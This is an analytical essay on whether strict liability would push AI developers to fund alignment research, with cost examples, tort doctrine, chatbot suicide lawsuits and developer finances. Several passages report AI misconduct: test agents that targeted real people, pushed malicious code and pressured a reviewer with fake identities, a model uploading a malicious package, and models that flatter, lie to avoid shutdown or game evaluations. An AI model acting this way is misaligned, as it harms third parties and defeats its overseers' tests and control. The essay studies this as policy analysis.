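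Tsoy also considers a law that moves some of the existing accident costs from the businesses to the provider. The provider raises its fees to cover them, and the amount of safety training stays the same. If strict liability mainly made developers pay for accidents that their business customers already pay for, it would change little besides who pays directly.

A law that creates new liability makes the provider or its customers pay for harm that previously cost them nothing. In Tsoy's model, this increases safety training if training can prevent most of the new costs. If it can't, the liability mostly makes AI less profitable, and the provider and its customers may invest less than before.

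Tsoy's model assumes that the businesses are alike and that AI doesn't let one of them drive the others out, and it excludes catastrophic risks. More importantly, "safety investment" in the model means collecting more data for known kinds of training, such as teaching a model not to give unqualified advice. No business in the model looks for a method that might not exist. The model therefore gives good reason to think the market will pay for some routine safety work, but much less reason to think it will pay for alignment research that may fail.

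### Harm to people who aren't customers

These incentives depend on someone in the market caring about the harm. Weil distinguishes harm to users from harm to third parties. Users who have a bad experience can switch to a competitor, demand compensation or stop using AI. This gives the developer a reason to improve, though it works imperfectly when users don't notice the harm or find it hard to switch. But when an AI agent steals people's identities through phishing, the victims aren't the developer's customers and can't pressure it by leaving. The agent's user may even be pleased with it if it makes them money and nobody catches it.

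Business customers partly protect strangers. A bank doesn't want its AI agent to break into another company's network, because that company might sue the bank. But a customer will pay to prevent harm to strangers only to the extent that it expects to suffer for that harm itself.

The effect of strict liability therefore depends on how much of the everyday harm customers already bear. Suppose, generously, that the developer can raise its fees by the full amount it saves its customers. As before, each new everyday programme removes a fifth of the remaining harm.

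| Share of everyday harm that customers bear | Programmes funded without strict liability | Programmes funded with strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 0 | 2 |

At 80%, the first programme would bring in $160 million in fees, and the developer would fund it without strict liability. The second would bring in only $128 million, so the developer would fund it only under strict liability. At 50%, even the first would bring in only $100 million.

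Bargaining could also make the gains in the last column smaller. In Tsoy's model, a provider that cuts its own liability also has to share that saving with customers, who know its costs have fallen and negotiate a lower fee. A developer that kept only half of each saving would gain at most $100 million from an everyday programme and wouldn't fund any of them, with or without strict liability. This matters most for large customers who negotiate their contracts. A developer that charges everyone a posted price can probably keep more of the saving.

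Catastrophic harm falls mostly on people outside the company, but a disaster could also ruin the developer. Suppose the $5 trillion disaster would destroy a company worth $1 trillion, because its customers would leave and governments would shut it down. Cutting the annual chance of disaster from 0.10% to 0.08% is worth $200 million to its shareholders, so they would want the programme even if they owed no damages. If each further programme also removed a fifth of the remaining risk, the shareholders would pay for only two programmes, while someone who counted the full $5 trillion would pay for nine. Strict liability is supposed to close that gap, but it can do so only if the developer can still pay damages after the disaster.

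Neither market pressure nor lawsuits do much to discourage some kinds of harm. Bengio and colleagues treat effects on jobs and human autonomy as systemic risks, separate from misuse and malfunction. If millions of people gradually get worse at making decisions without a chatbot, none of them can easily show how much one developer's model harmed them. Bengio and colleagues also note that evidence about AI risks emerges slowly, and that systematic data on the frequency and severity of even well-documented harms, such as scams and blackmail, is limited. Even under strict liability, a victim has to prove that a particular model caused the injury, so developers would have little more reason to study slow, widespread harms than they have now.

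### New research and new labels

Strict liability would probably add the most research on harms that fall on strangers, happen often enough to produce regular claims, and leave evidence of which model caused them. Fraud and computer break-ins by AI agents fit this description. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to prevent them, and the victims can't reward a developer for finding one. Interpretability research could also benefit if it helped prevent them.

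Strict liability would add much less to work that customers already want. Developers will keep training models to refuse to give unqualified legal advice, because companies with public chatbots will pay for it. They will also keep monitoring their own agents. Anthropic's real-time monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. If a strict liability law passed, a developer could describe all this work as a response to the law, even though it would have done the work anyway.

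The vague boundary around safety research makes such relabelling easy. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for instance, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a way to limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their work to avoid the limit, and they would rather count some safety work as capabilities work than count some capabilities work as safety work.

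Relabeling existing research doesn't lower a developer's damages, but it could mislead legislators about whether their law worked. If the share Anthropic reported rose from 6% to 9% a year after a liability law passed, the increase might be new research or old research under a new name. Audited reports of the kind Lifland proposes would help most if they began before the law took effect.

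## Research on harms that reach court and research on catastrophic harms

Strict liability spares victims from proving fault, but a claim still needs an injured person, a kind of loss that courts compensate, and evidence that the developer's model caused it. A developer therefore saves money only by preventing harms that would have led to a successful claim, and its models may cause many others. Weil's argument is strongest if alignment research prevents the same harms that lead to claims. This often looks doubtful for catastrophes and the incidents that might warn of them, though the same research might help prevent both kinds of harm.

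### What a victim still has to prove

The victims of the phishing agent can use their bank statements to prove what they lost, but American courts compensate physical injuries and property damage more readily than purely financial or emotional losses. Ramakrishnan's proposed extension of negligence law would cover the fraud, but not a penalty that someone paid after following a chatbot's bad tax advice, because giving bad advice is not much like a crime.

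Causation is often harder to prove. The victim has to show that the injury would not have happened without the model. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the suit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI has alleged that he already had a mental illness. A jury would have to consider that allegation under either rule, because it bears on what caused the death, not on whether OpenAI was careful.

Strict liability might even make causation harder to prove. As in the overdose case, judges tend to be lenient about causation once a plaintiff has shown that the defendant behaved badly. Ramakrishnan also cites a case about a ship's captain who decided not to search for a crew member last seen more than five hours earlier. The shipowner had to pay full damages, although nobody could show that a search would have saved the man. Under strict liability, plaintiffs don't have to show bad behaviour, so judges might examine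 causation more strictly and dismiss more cases. Ramakrishnan calls this speculative, but if it happened, some victims who can prove carelessness but not causation would lose cases they would win today, even as strict liability helped those who can't prove carelessness.

### Misconduct and harm that lead to no claim

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had targeted real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs, and most of the misconduct came from one Anthropic model. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

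The incident is a very clear example of what alignment researchers want to prevent, but it gave nobody much to sue over, since the reviewer only lost some time. Even if the code had been accepted and done damage, the developers would have had an obvious defence, because AISI had deliberately switched off their safety filters and given the agents internet access. Suing AISI might not have worked either, because many governments are immune from liability by default, as Weil notes.

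An incident like this may be the best warning anyone gets before a catastrophe. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. But a developer owes no damages for a near miss, a smaller incident caused by a fault that could have caused a catastrophe, unless it hurts someone. Weil's proposal to award punitive damages for near misses also requires a victim whose injury a court can compensate.

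Other attacks cause damage, but the victims can't tell which model the attacker used. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in real cyberattacks. Much of this evidence comes from AI companies' own security analyses, which victims can't easily check. An attacker who uses a model through the developer's servers may leave logs there, but one who downloads an open-weight model may leave none outside their own computer. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to prefer open-weight release, the riskier kind.

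Courts have dealt with untraceable products before. Some women developed cancer because their mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy, but decades later they couldn't find out which company had made the pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let such plaintiffs collect from manufacturers in proportion to their market share. This approach may fit AI less well, because DES was much the same whichever company made it, while AI models differ in what they will help an attacker do.

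Market-share liability would also weaken the incentive to do research. If a developer with 30% of the market prevents $200 million of untraceable harm, the industry's liability falls by $200 million, but the developer's own liability falls by only $60 million.

Some of the worst scenarios involve a model that nobody has sold. If a malicious employee steals a model and uses it to kill many people, products liability doesn't apply, because it covers only products that a company sells or distributes. Ramakrishnan says it also excludes models that developers use internally, and notes that negligence law covers both cases. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would cover them too if the harm were large enough. A strict liability regime based on product law would therefore give developers less reason to study how a model behaves inside the company than a regime based on a broad statute.

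Weil accepts that liability can't realistically reach some harms. AI-generated misinformation may affect an election without giving any voter grounds to sue. A developer might also publish details of its training methods that help weaker rivals catch up, which pushes the leading companies to move faster and take less care. If one of those companies later causes an accident, nobody could sensibly sue the developer that published the details.

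### What the two research programmes now save

In the example, each research programme costs $150 million, and both looked worthwhile when the developer paid for all harm. Suppose instead that the developer pays for 80% of everyday harm, by value, and that a court could trace only one catastrophe in ten to the developer.

| Programme | Harm prevented per year | Share that leads to payment | Saving in damages | Funded at $150 million? |
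|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday harm | $200 million | 80% | $160 million | Yes |
| Catastrophic harm | $1 billion | 10% | $100 million | No |

The developer turns down the catastrophic-harm programme, although it would prevent five times as much harm as the everyday one. It would fund the catastrophic-harm programme only if courts could trace at least 15% of catastrophes. The everyday programme saves the developer only $10 million more than it costs. If awards also averaged 90% of the true harm, that programme would save $144 million, less than it costs, and the developer would drop it too.

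The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, and for some disasters it is probably too low. Governments would investigate a $5 trillion disaster far more thoroughly than the police investigate a phishing email. If an agent running on the developer's own servers caused it, investigators could probably identify the model from the logs, if the logs survived. The figure seems more realistic if an attacker designed a pathogen with a downloaded model. Problems of proof therefore weaken the incentive to study misuse more than the incentive to study runaway agents.

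They also affect which everyday harms a developer studies. Suppose it could spend $150 million to prevent $170 million of harm, all of which it would have had to pay for, or the same amount to prevent $300 million of harm, of which it would have had to pay for only 40%. The first project saves it $170 million and the second $120 million, so it funds only the first. For the same reason, developers will tend to prefer research on harms from conversations that users have saved to research on scams whose victims never learn that a model was involved.

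### The chatbot suicide cases

The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide offer some evidence of how developers respond when everyday harm reaches court. The families are suing under existing law, so the cases don't test a strict liability statute. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the plaintiffs in *Raine* argue that ChatGPT is a defective product because it didn't perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Under that test, courts assess the product instead of the company's care, so the claim is closer to strict liability than a negligence claim is.

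Megan Garcia brought the first major case in October 2024. She sued Character.AI, a start-up whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle her case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, so no jury heard her product liability claim. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. Dawn reports that the filings did not disclose the terms, so other developers can't use them to estimate what a similar case would cost.

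Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. The company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that it had also struggled to make money, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason.

In February 2026, a California court ordered the coordination of twelve of the cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. The motion to coordinate the cases discussed eight of them, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's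 *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that in November 2026 the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

Later suits cover a wider range of harm. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Other plaintiffs are suing on behalf of people other than the user. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a former tech worker killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him, and that OpenAI has failed to get a suit over the deaths dismissed.

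In a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Strict liability might not defeat that argument, because courts often limit liability to foreseeable kinds of harm even when the plaintiff doesn't have to prove fault.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for calling its products safe when they were not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also complain about agents that commit computer crimes against their users' wishes, and that Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. These claims are much more closely related to alignment research than the suicide cases are. The states also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled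 pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, though a company could respond to such a claim either by funding the research it promised or by making fewer promises.

### What the companies built

Character.AI and OpenAI announced several changes after the first suits. Most were safeguards for existing products.

| Response | Company and date | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | OpenAI, September 2025 | Product safeguard |
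| Retraining ChatGPT to handle signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts and emotional reliance | OpenAI, October 2025 | Mostly known methods |
| No open-ended chats for users under 18 | Character.AI, November 2025 | Product restriction |
| Promise to fund a non-profit AI safety lab | Character.AI, October 2025 | New research |
| Up to $2 million in grants for outside research on AI and mental health | OpenAI, December 2025 | New research |

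OpenAI's grants come to about 1% of the cost of one $150 million programme. They may well be useful, but they support research on how chatbots affect people's mental health, which is quite different from making a model reliably do what its developer intends. Character.AI said its planned lab would work on safety alignment for AI entertainment, but the company was bankrupt within a year and so is unlikely to fund long-term research.

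OpenAI retrained ChatGPT with help from more than 170 mental health experts and estimated that unsatisfactory responses in these conversations fell by 65% to 80%. If that is roughly right, a developer can remove much of this everyday harm with methods it already has, and would then have less reason to pay for research into why models behave this way.

It is hard to know how much of this the lawsuits caused. OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, four months before the Raine family sued, because users complained publicly. In September, the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into companion chatbots, and in October, California passed a law on them. On 28 October, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, and Character.AI announced its restriction on under-18s the next day. The timing suggests that legislators influenced the company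 at least as much as Garcia's suit, which was by then a year old.

The companies may also be doing more research than the public record shows. A new training method takes longer to develop than parental controls, and a company being sued has good reason not to publicise that it is still trying to understand the problem. But neither company has announced a large alignment programme as a response to the suits.

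### What company researchers study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, published from January 2020 to March 2025. It compared the work of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with that of universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Problems that appear after release received less attention, with gaps in areas including healthcare, finance, misinformation, and persuasive or addictive features.

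Several of these gaps match the harms in the recent lawsuits. Liability would therefore probably lead companies to fund research they have neglected, such as how months of conversation with a chatbot affect a vulnerable person. That research may be well worth funding, but Weil predicts more than that. Companies already had reasons to study alignment, and suicide cases give them little additional reason unless alignment research also reduces suicides.

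These papers predate the suits against OpenAI, and they don't show whether the new work would add to alignment research or replace some of it. A company can raise a budget faster than it can find experienced researchers. If it moved an alignment team to work on the harms behind its most expensive lawsuits, total safety spending might rise while research on catastrophic harms fell.

### Research that prevents both kinds of harm

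The best reply on Weil's behalf is that everyday and catastrophic harms may have the same causes. One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Developers train models partly on human approval, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. Sycophancy may lead a chatbot to tell a delusional user that his mother really is spying on him, or lead an agent in charge of important work to tell its supervisors that a failed safety test succeeded. A training method that made models honest even when honesty is unwelcome could help in both cases, and a developer might pay for it to avoid liability for harms like the first.

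The same could be true of deception and of ignoring instructions. Similar fixes might work for an agent that lies to a customer to complete a sale and one that lies to its developer to avoid being shut down. If so, it wouldn't matter much that nobody can sue over the UK test, because smaller cases would already have given the developer a reason to study the problem.

Anthropic has published some evidence for this view. It investigated several incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity work, including one where Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Two problems recurred. Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it would take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both problems in its system cards, the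 documents it publishes about new models.

So minor misconduct can come before serious misconduct of the same type. Anthropic had noticed the milder behaviour, but the serious incidents still happened. Weil could reply that the milder behaviour probably cost Anthropic little, and that a legal bill would have prompted more work on it. That is plausible, but the investigation can't confirm it or rule it out. The investigation also compares agents only with other agents, so it provides little evidence on whether fixing a flattering chatbot would make an agent safer.

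Even a weak connection between the two kinds of research would be valuable. Suppose the everyday programme is also a quarter as effective against catastrophe as the dedicated programme, so that it lowers the yearly chance from 0.10% to 0.095%. That would prevent $250 million of expected harm a year, more than the $200 million of everyday harm it was meant to prevent. The developer would fund the programme for the savings on everyday harm, and the public would also benefit from the lower risk of catastrophe.

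The developer might instead choose a $100 million programme that cuts everyday harm just as much by training the model on the particular situations that led to claims, but does nothing about catastrophe. The $150 million programme also reduces catastrophic risk because it deals with the underlying cause. If courts can trace one catastrophe in ten, that reduction saves the developer only $25 million, so it won't spend the extra $50 million. Research on everyday harms helps prevent catastrophic ones mainly when fixing the underlying cause costs about as much as correcting particular failures, or when correcting them doesn't work.

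Parental controls do nothing about a dishonest agent. Research on why a model sometimes ignores an instruction it has clearly understood is much more likely to help, and a developer may need that research if the problem reappears elsewhere after each narrow fix. In that situation, a steady flow of everyday claims could lead the developer to fund good alignment research. The developer would learn from the claims that its fixes were failing, which is hard to learn from its own tests.

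Those tests are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer could train away deception in its tests and leave the model deceptive elsewhere. If that deception caused everyday harm, new claims might reveal the mistake within a few years. But if the model behaves well until it has a chance to do something catastrophic, there may be no smaller claims beforehand.

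Some catastrophic risks have no everyday equivalent. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs a model that follows instructions faithfully, so research that makes models more obedient would not stop him. To prevent this, a developer has to find out whether its model contains dangerous knowledge, and then find a way to remove that knowledge or keep the model from revealing it. Lawsuits over suicide and fraud give developers very little reason to do this work.

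## Harms larger than a developer can pay for

Even if courts could trace every catastrophe to the right developer, victims could collect only what that developer has, and no company has the $5 trillion that the example disaster would cost. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court would award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this changes spending on safety.

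Someone with $30,000, he points out, will treat an accident that leads to $100,000 in damages just like one that leads to $30,000. Companies have the same incentive. With p and H again standing for the probability and size of a harm, let A be the developer's reachable assets, meaning what claimants could collect from it afterwards, including its insurance. Under strict liability, the developer's expected payment is

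p × min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. For everyday harm that is H, so nothing changes. For a large enough catastrophe it is A.

Suppose the developer in the example has $500 billion in reachable assets. The programme to prevent catastrophes lowers the yearly chance of disaster from 0.10% to 0.08%, which cuts the developer's expected damages from $500 million to $400 million. The developer would turn the programme down because it costs $150 million and saves only $100 million, although it would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. The developer would need $750 billion in reachable assets to break even. If courts could also trace only one catastrophe in ten to the developer, the $100 million saving would fall to $10 million.

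Limited assets also affect the decision to release a model. Shavell describes an electric company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it could never pay more than it has. Similarly, the developer in the example expects to pay $500 million a year for catastrophes, so it would release a model that earns it $2 billion a year even if nobody else benefited and the expected harm was $5 billion.

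The risk of bankruptcy also gives a company a small reason to fund research. If the company goes bankrupt, it would have lost the research money anyway, so the research really costs it slightly less than its price. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this effect is smaller when accidents are rarer. In the example, it lowers the real cost of the $150 million programme by little more than $100,000.

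### Making a disaster less likely, or making it smaller

The developer still saves something when research makes a catastrophe less likely, because it is less likely to lose its $500 billion. But research that only makes the catastrophe smaller saves it nothing unless the harm falls below $500 billion. A programme that reduced the harm from $5 trillion to $4 trillion, without changing the 0.10% chance, would prevent the same $1 billion of expected harm as the catastrophic programme. It would save the developer no damages, because the developer would lose everything in either disaster.

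Ramakrishnan applies this to how a developer releases a model. Suppose one kind of release carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage and a more profitable kind carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Strict liability gives a developer with less than $1 trillion no reason to choose the safer release. Weil's example in *Your AI Breaks It?* is an AI system that kills a million people. Once damages have bankrupted the company and exhausted its insurance, Weil writes, further harm is irrelevant to its financial interests.

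*Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) formally compares precautions that make an accident less likely with those that reduce its harm. For a shipowner, navigation equipment is the first kind and lifeboats are the second. Owners who could not pay for the harm from a wreck will buy too little navigation equipment, but they will buy either the right number of lifeboats or none. A few lifeboats would cost money and still leave the owner bankrupt after a wreck, so lifeboats are worth buying only if there are enough to keep the owner solvent.

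In the AI example, a programme that only limits the damage from a disaster would have to reduce that damage from $5 trillion to $350 billion or less to be worth $150 million to the developer. Reducing it to $4.85 trillion would be enough to make the programme worth $150 million to society.

Alignment research contains both kinds of work. A training method that makes agents less likely to break into other companies' networks is like the navigation equipment. Research on how to detect a rogue agent and shut down all its copies within an hour is more like the lifeboats, and a developer that expects to be ruined anyway has little financial reason to pay for it. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find cases where an owner without lifeboats spends too much on navigation, because each wreck costs him more than it would with lifeboats. That can happen only if lifeboats would have reduced the damage to an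 amount he could pay, so a $5 trillion disaster is unlikely to prompt this extra spending.

### When negligence works better

Ramakrishnan considers insolvency a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model has a 2% chance of doing $200 billion of harm if the developer does nothing to prevent it. The developer can choose one of three safety regimes. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

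| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected damages under strict liability | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime because the advanced one would cost it another $40 million and save it only $25 million in damages. Society would be much better off with the comprehensive regime.

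Now suppose the rule is negligence, and a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care and treat anything less as careless. The developer can then spend $50 million on the advanced regime and owe no damages, or choose the basic regime at a total expected cost of $60 million. It chooses the advanced regime, which halves the risk. Under negligence, taking reasonable care removes liability entirely, whereas under strict liability it only makes a payment less likely.

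Ramakrishnan's own figures suggest that negligence would not give this developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime. He thinks that negligence would also provide one, depending on how well the court's view of reasonable care tracks the reductions in risk. But the comprehensive regime costs $200 million, while a developer that did nothing would expect to lose only $100 million. If the court required the comprehensive regime, the developer would fall back on the basic one and risk bankruptcy. The result would be less safe than if the court had required only the advanced regime.

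The developer also has to believe that a jury can tell the regimes apart. If the developer would certainly lose in court with the basic regime, the advanced one is worth its price only if it gives the developer at least a 60% chance of winning. If juries would excuse the basic regime more than 20% of the time, the developer would choose the basic regime even if the advanced one guaranteed a win.

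A negligence rule may also give lawyers more influence inside the company, because a general counsel can tell executives that thorough testing and good safeguards might save it from ruin in court. Ramakrishnan notes that lawyers can't make this argument under strict liability, so more of these decisions are left to businesspeople and programmers, who may be less sensitive to the risk.

The advantage of negligence is less certain for research, because courts are unlikely to fault a developer for research it didn't fund. In the running example, a developer that a court would find careless expects to lose $500 million a year, so it would willingly spend the $150 million on the catastrophic programme if that would clear it. It would do so even with only $150 billion in reachable assets, compared with the $750 billion it needs under strict liability. This fits Shavell's general result that negligence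 leads to proper care at lower levels of wealth.

Negligence is also weakened if victims must prove causation. The programme prevents one disaster in five, so the other four would have happened anyway. If victims could win only by showing that the missing research would have prevented their disaster, skipping it would cost the developer $100 million in expected damages, the same as under strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, find that in more realistic versions of Shavell's model, negligence can even lead to less care than strict liability. So negligence probably gives developers a stronger incentive than strict liability mainly for tests and safeguards that a jury can recognise, such as those in Ramakrishnan's regimes, and does little to encourage research that might fail.

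### Companies with little to lose

The formula treats A as fixed, but a developer's assets may depend on the decision it is making. Suppose a start-up will run out of money unless its next model succeeds. If it releases the model now, it has a 50% chance of becoming worth $40 billion and a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. Otherwise it fails without causing a disaster. Six more months of safety research would remove the risk of disaster, but rivals would get ahead, reducing the chance of success to 45%.

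Releasing now is worth $20 billion to the shareholders, $2 billion more than waiting, but it imposes $4 billion of expected harm on everyone else. Strict liability doesn't change their decision, because the disaster would leave the company worthless, just as an ordinary failure would. A company with $500 billion in other assets would wait.

Trout discusses a more general model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which the owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its present assets. The company may take more care than is efficient if lawsuits are the main threat to its survival. But if the main threat is poor profits, it takes less care than the judgment-proof formula alone predicts, because spending on safety raises the risk of bankruptcy. Some studies have found that companies with low operating margins have less safe products or more workplace injuries.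 Trout cautions that tight budgets could explain these results even if the companies weren't deliberately gambling.

He expects that many AI start-ups worry more about falling behind competitors than about a rare disaster. That description fits the largest start-ups less well than it did in 2025. Anthropic reported its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). But it has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power, and Williams calculates that its yearly revenue must grow to hundreds of billions to recoup that spending. If growth stalled, a company that looks very secure financially today could come under pressure to take risks with its next model.

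### How much developers could pay now

Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, found little sign that the largest frontier developers are judgment-proof, contrary to his expectations and his earlier work. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and he thought it extremely unlikely that any would be unable to pay. He thought insolvency was very plausible for start-ups, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors. He concluded that competition and other pressures probably distort spending on safety at least as much as limited assets do.

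His test was whether a company could pay $20 billion. He chose that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. As an informal check, he asks readers whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He guesses that they wouldn't. That seems fair for accidents of that size, but it does not settle what happens when the harm is 250 times as large.

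Anthropic was worth about $60 billion when Trout wrote. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). It had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares to the public that October, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Williams found that at the end of June only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash.

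Anthropic could now pay Trout's $20 billion six times over from that cash, but its May valuation would cover less than a fifth of a $5 trillion disaster. Even a company worth twice as much would be judgment-proof for a harm of that size.

A developer's rich parent company helps victims only if they can sue it. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose market value was in the trillions of dollars in 2025. If a developer is a division of a company, claimants can pursue everything the company owns, but if it is a separate subsidiary, they can usually reach only the subsidiary's assets, unless a court "pierces the corporate veil" and holds the owner liable. Shavell lists holding owners liable among the ways to reduce the judgment-proof problem, since an owner with assets at stake may control the risk. Trout thinks xAI was less judgment-proof than other start-ups partly because Elon Musk backed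 it, but Musk would have been free to let it go bankrupt.

Insurance adds very little to these sums. An extra $20 billion of cover would raise the catastrophic programme's expected saving in damages by only $4 million. Trout says existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Anthropic warns investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

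### What a disaster would leave

Market value is a poor guide to what victims could collect. The May valuation was roughly 20 times Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue, so most of it reflected expected future profits. Those profits depend on customers staying and governments letting the company operate. Trout adds that a start-up's main assets are its algorithms and its staff. Algorithms are hard to sell in bankruptcy, and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

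A company could lose much of its value even if someone else caused the disaster. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic's filing lists a significant safety incident involving any company's frontier AI as a risk to its business. If a disaster left a developer like Anthropic with only $131 billion in cash, the catastrophic programme would save it only $26 million in damages.

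Victims would also have to share the developer's remaining assets with other creditors. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts a "$441 billion asterisk" on the business because of its commitments. If suppliers claimed $800 billion and disaster victims $200 billion, all with equal priority, the victims would get a fifth of the remaining assets. Suppliers could probably reduce their claims by renting the computers to someone else. Shareholders would lose everything however the assets were divided, so the division affects victims' compensation more than shareholders' incentive to prevent the disaster.

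The fall in value also affects those reasons. The $100 million saving calculated above counted only damages, but shareholders also care about what the disaster does to the business. Suppose the $1 trillion developer from the earlier discussion of market incentives faces claims that exceed whatever value it has left after the disaster.

| Company's value after the disaster, before paying claims | Programme's yearly worth to shareholders without liability | Programme's yearly worth with strict liability |
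|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200 million | $200 million |
| $500 billion | $100 million | $200 million |
| $900 billion | $20 million | $200 million |

Strict liability adds no incentive if the disaster would wipe out the company anyway, because shareholders already stand to lose $1 trillion and claimants would have nothing to collect. If the company would otherwise keep half its value, liability puts that half at risk too, which makes the $150 million programme worth funding. So strict liability matters most for disasters that a developer could otherwise survive with much of its value intact, perhaps because the victims are third parties and its customers still need its models.

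In none of these cases is the programme worth more than $200 million a year to shareholders, though it prevents $1 billion of harm.

The prospect of a government rescue could weaken even that incentive. Trout points out that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail, and that banks' expectation of rescue contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. If the shareholders of the $1 trillion developer expected a rescue to preserve $300 billion of their investment, the programme would be worth $140 million to them and they would reject it. A government could rescue the business and still wipe out its shareholders, but they may not expect that.

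### Strict liability for catastrophes alone

The Future of Life Institute's model bill imposes strict liability only above its catastrophe thresholds, one of which is $1 billion in property damage. A large developer could pay for many of the disasters this covers. If an agent disabled a power grid and did $10 billion of damage, a developer with $500 billion would bear the whole cost, so it would have good reason to fund research that made such an accident less likely or less severe.

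Research on these smaller catastrophes could help with the largest ones. Suppose the developer's models also have a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and the programme aimed at the $5 trillion disaster would cut this chance by a fifth. The programme would then save the developer $200 million in expected damages from the smaller disaster and $100 million from the larger one, which makes it easily worth its cost. If the smaller disaster would do only $10 billion of damage, the $200 million saving falls to $20 million, and the developer turns the programme down.

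The effect of a rule that covers only catastrophes therefore depends on how much of the danger lies between $1 billion and the developer's reachable assets. Nobody has good data on this. Developers that worry mainly about the power grid would respond much more strongly than those that worry mainly about a pandemic or a loss of control over AI.

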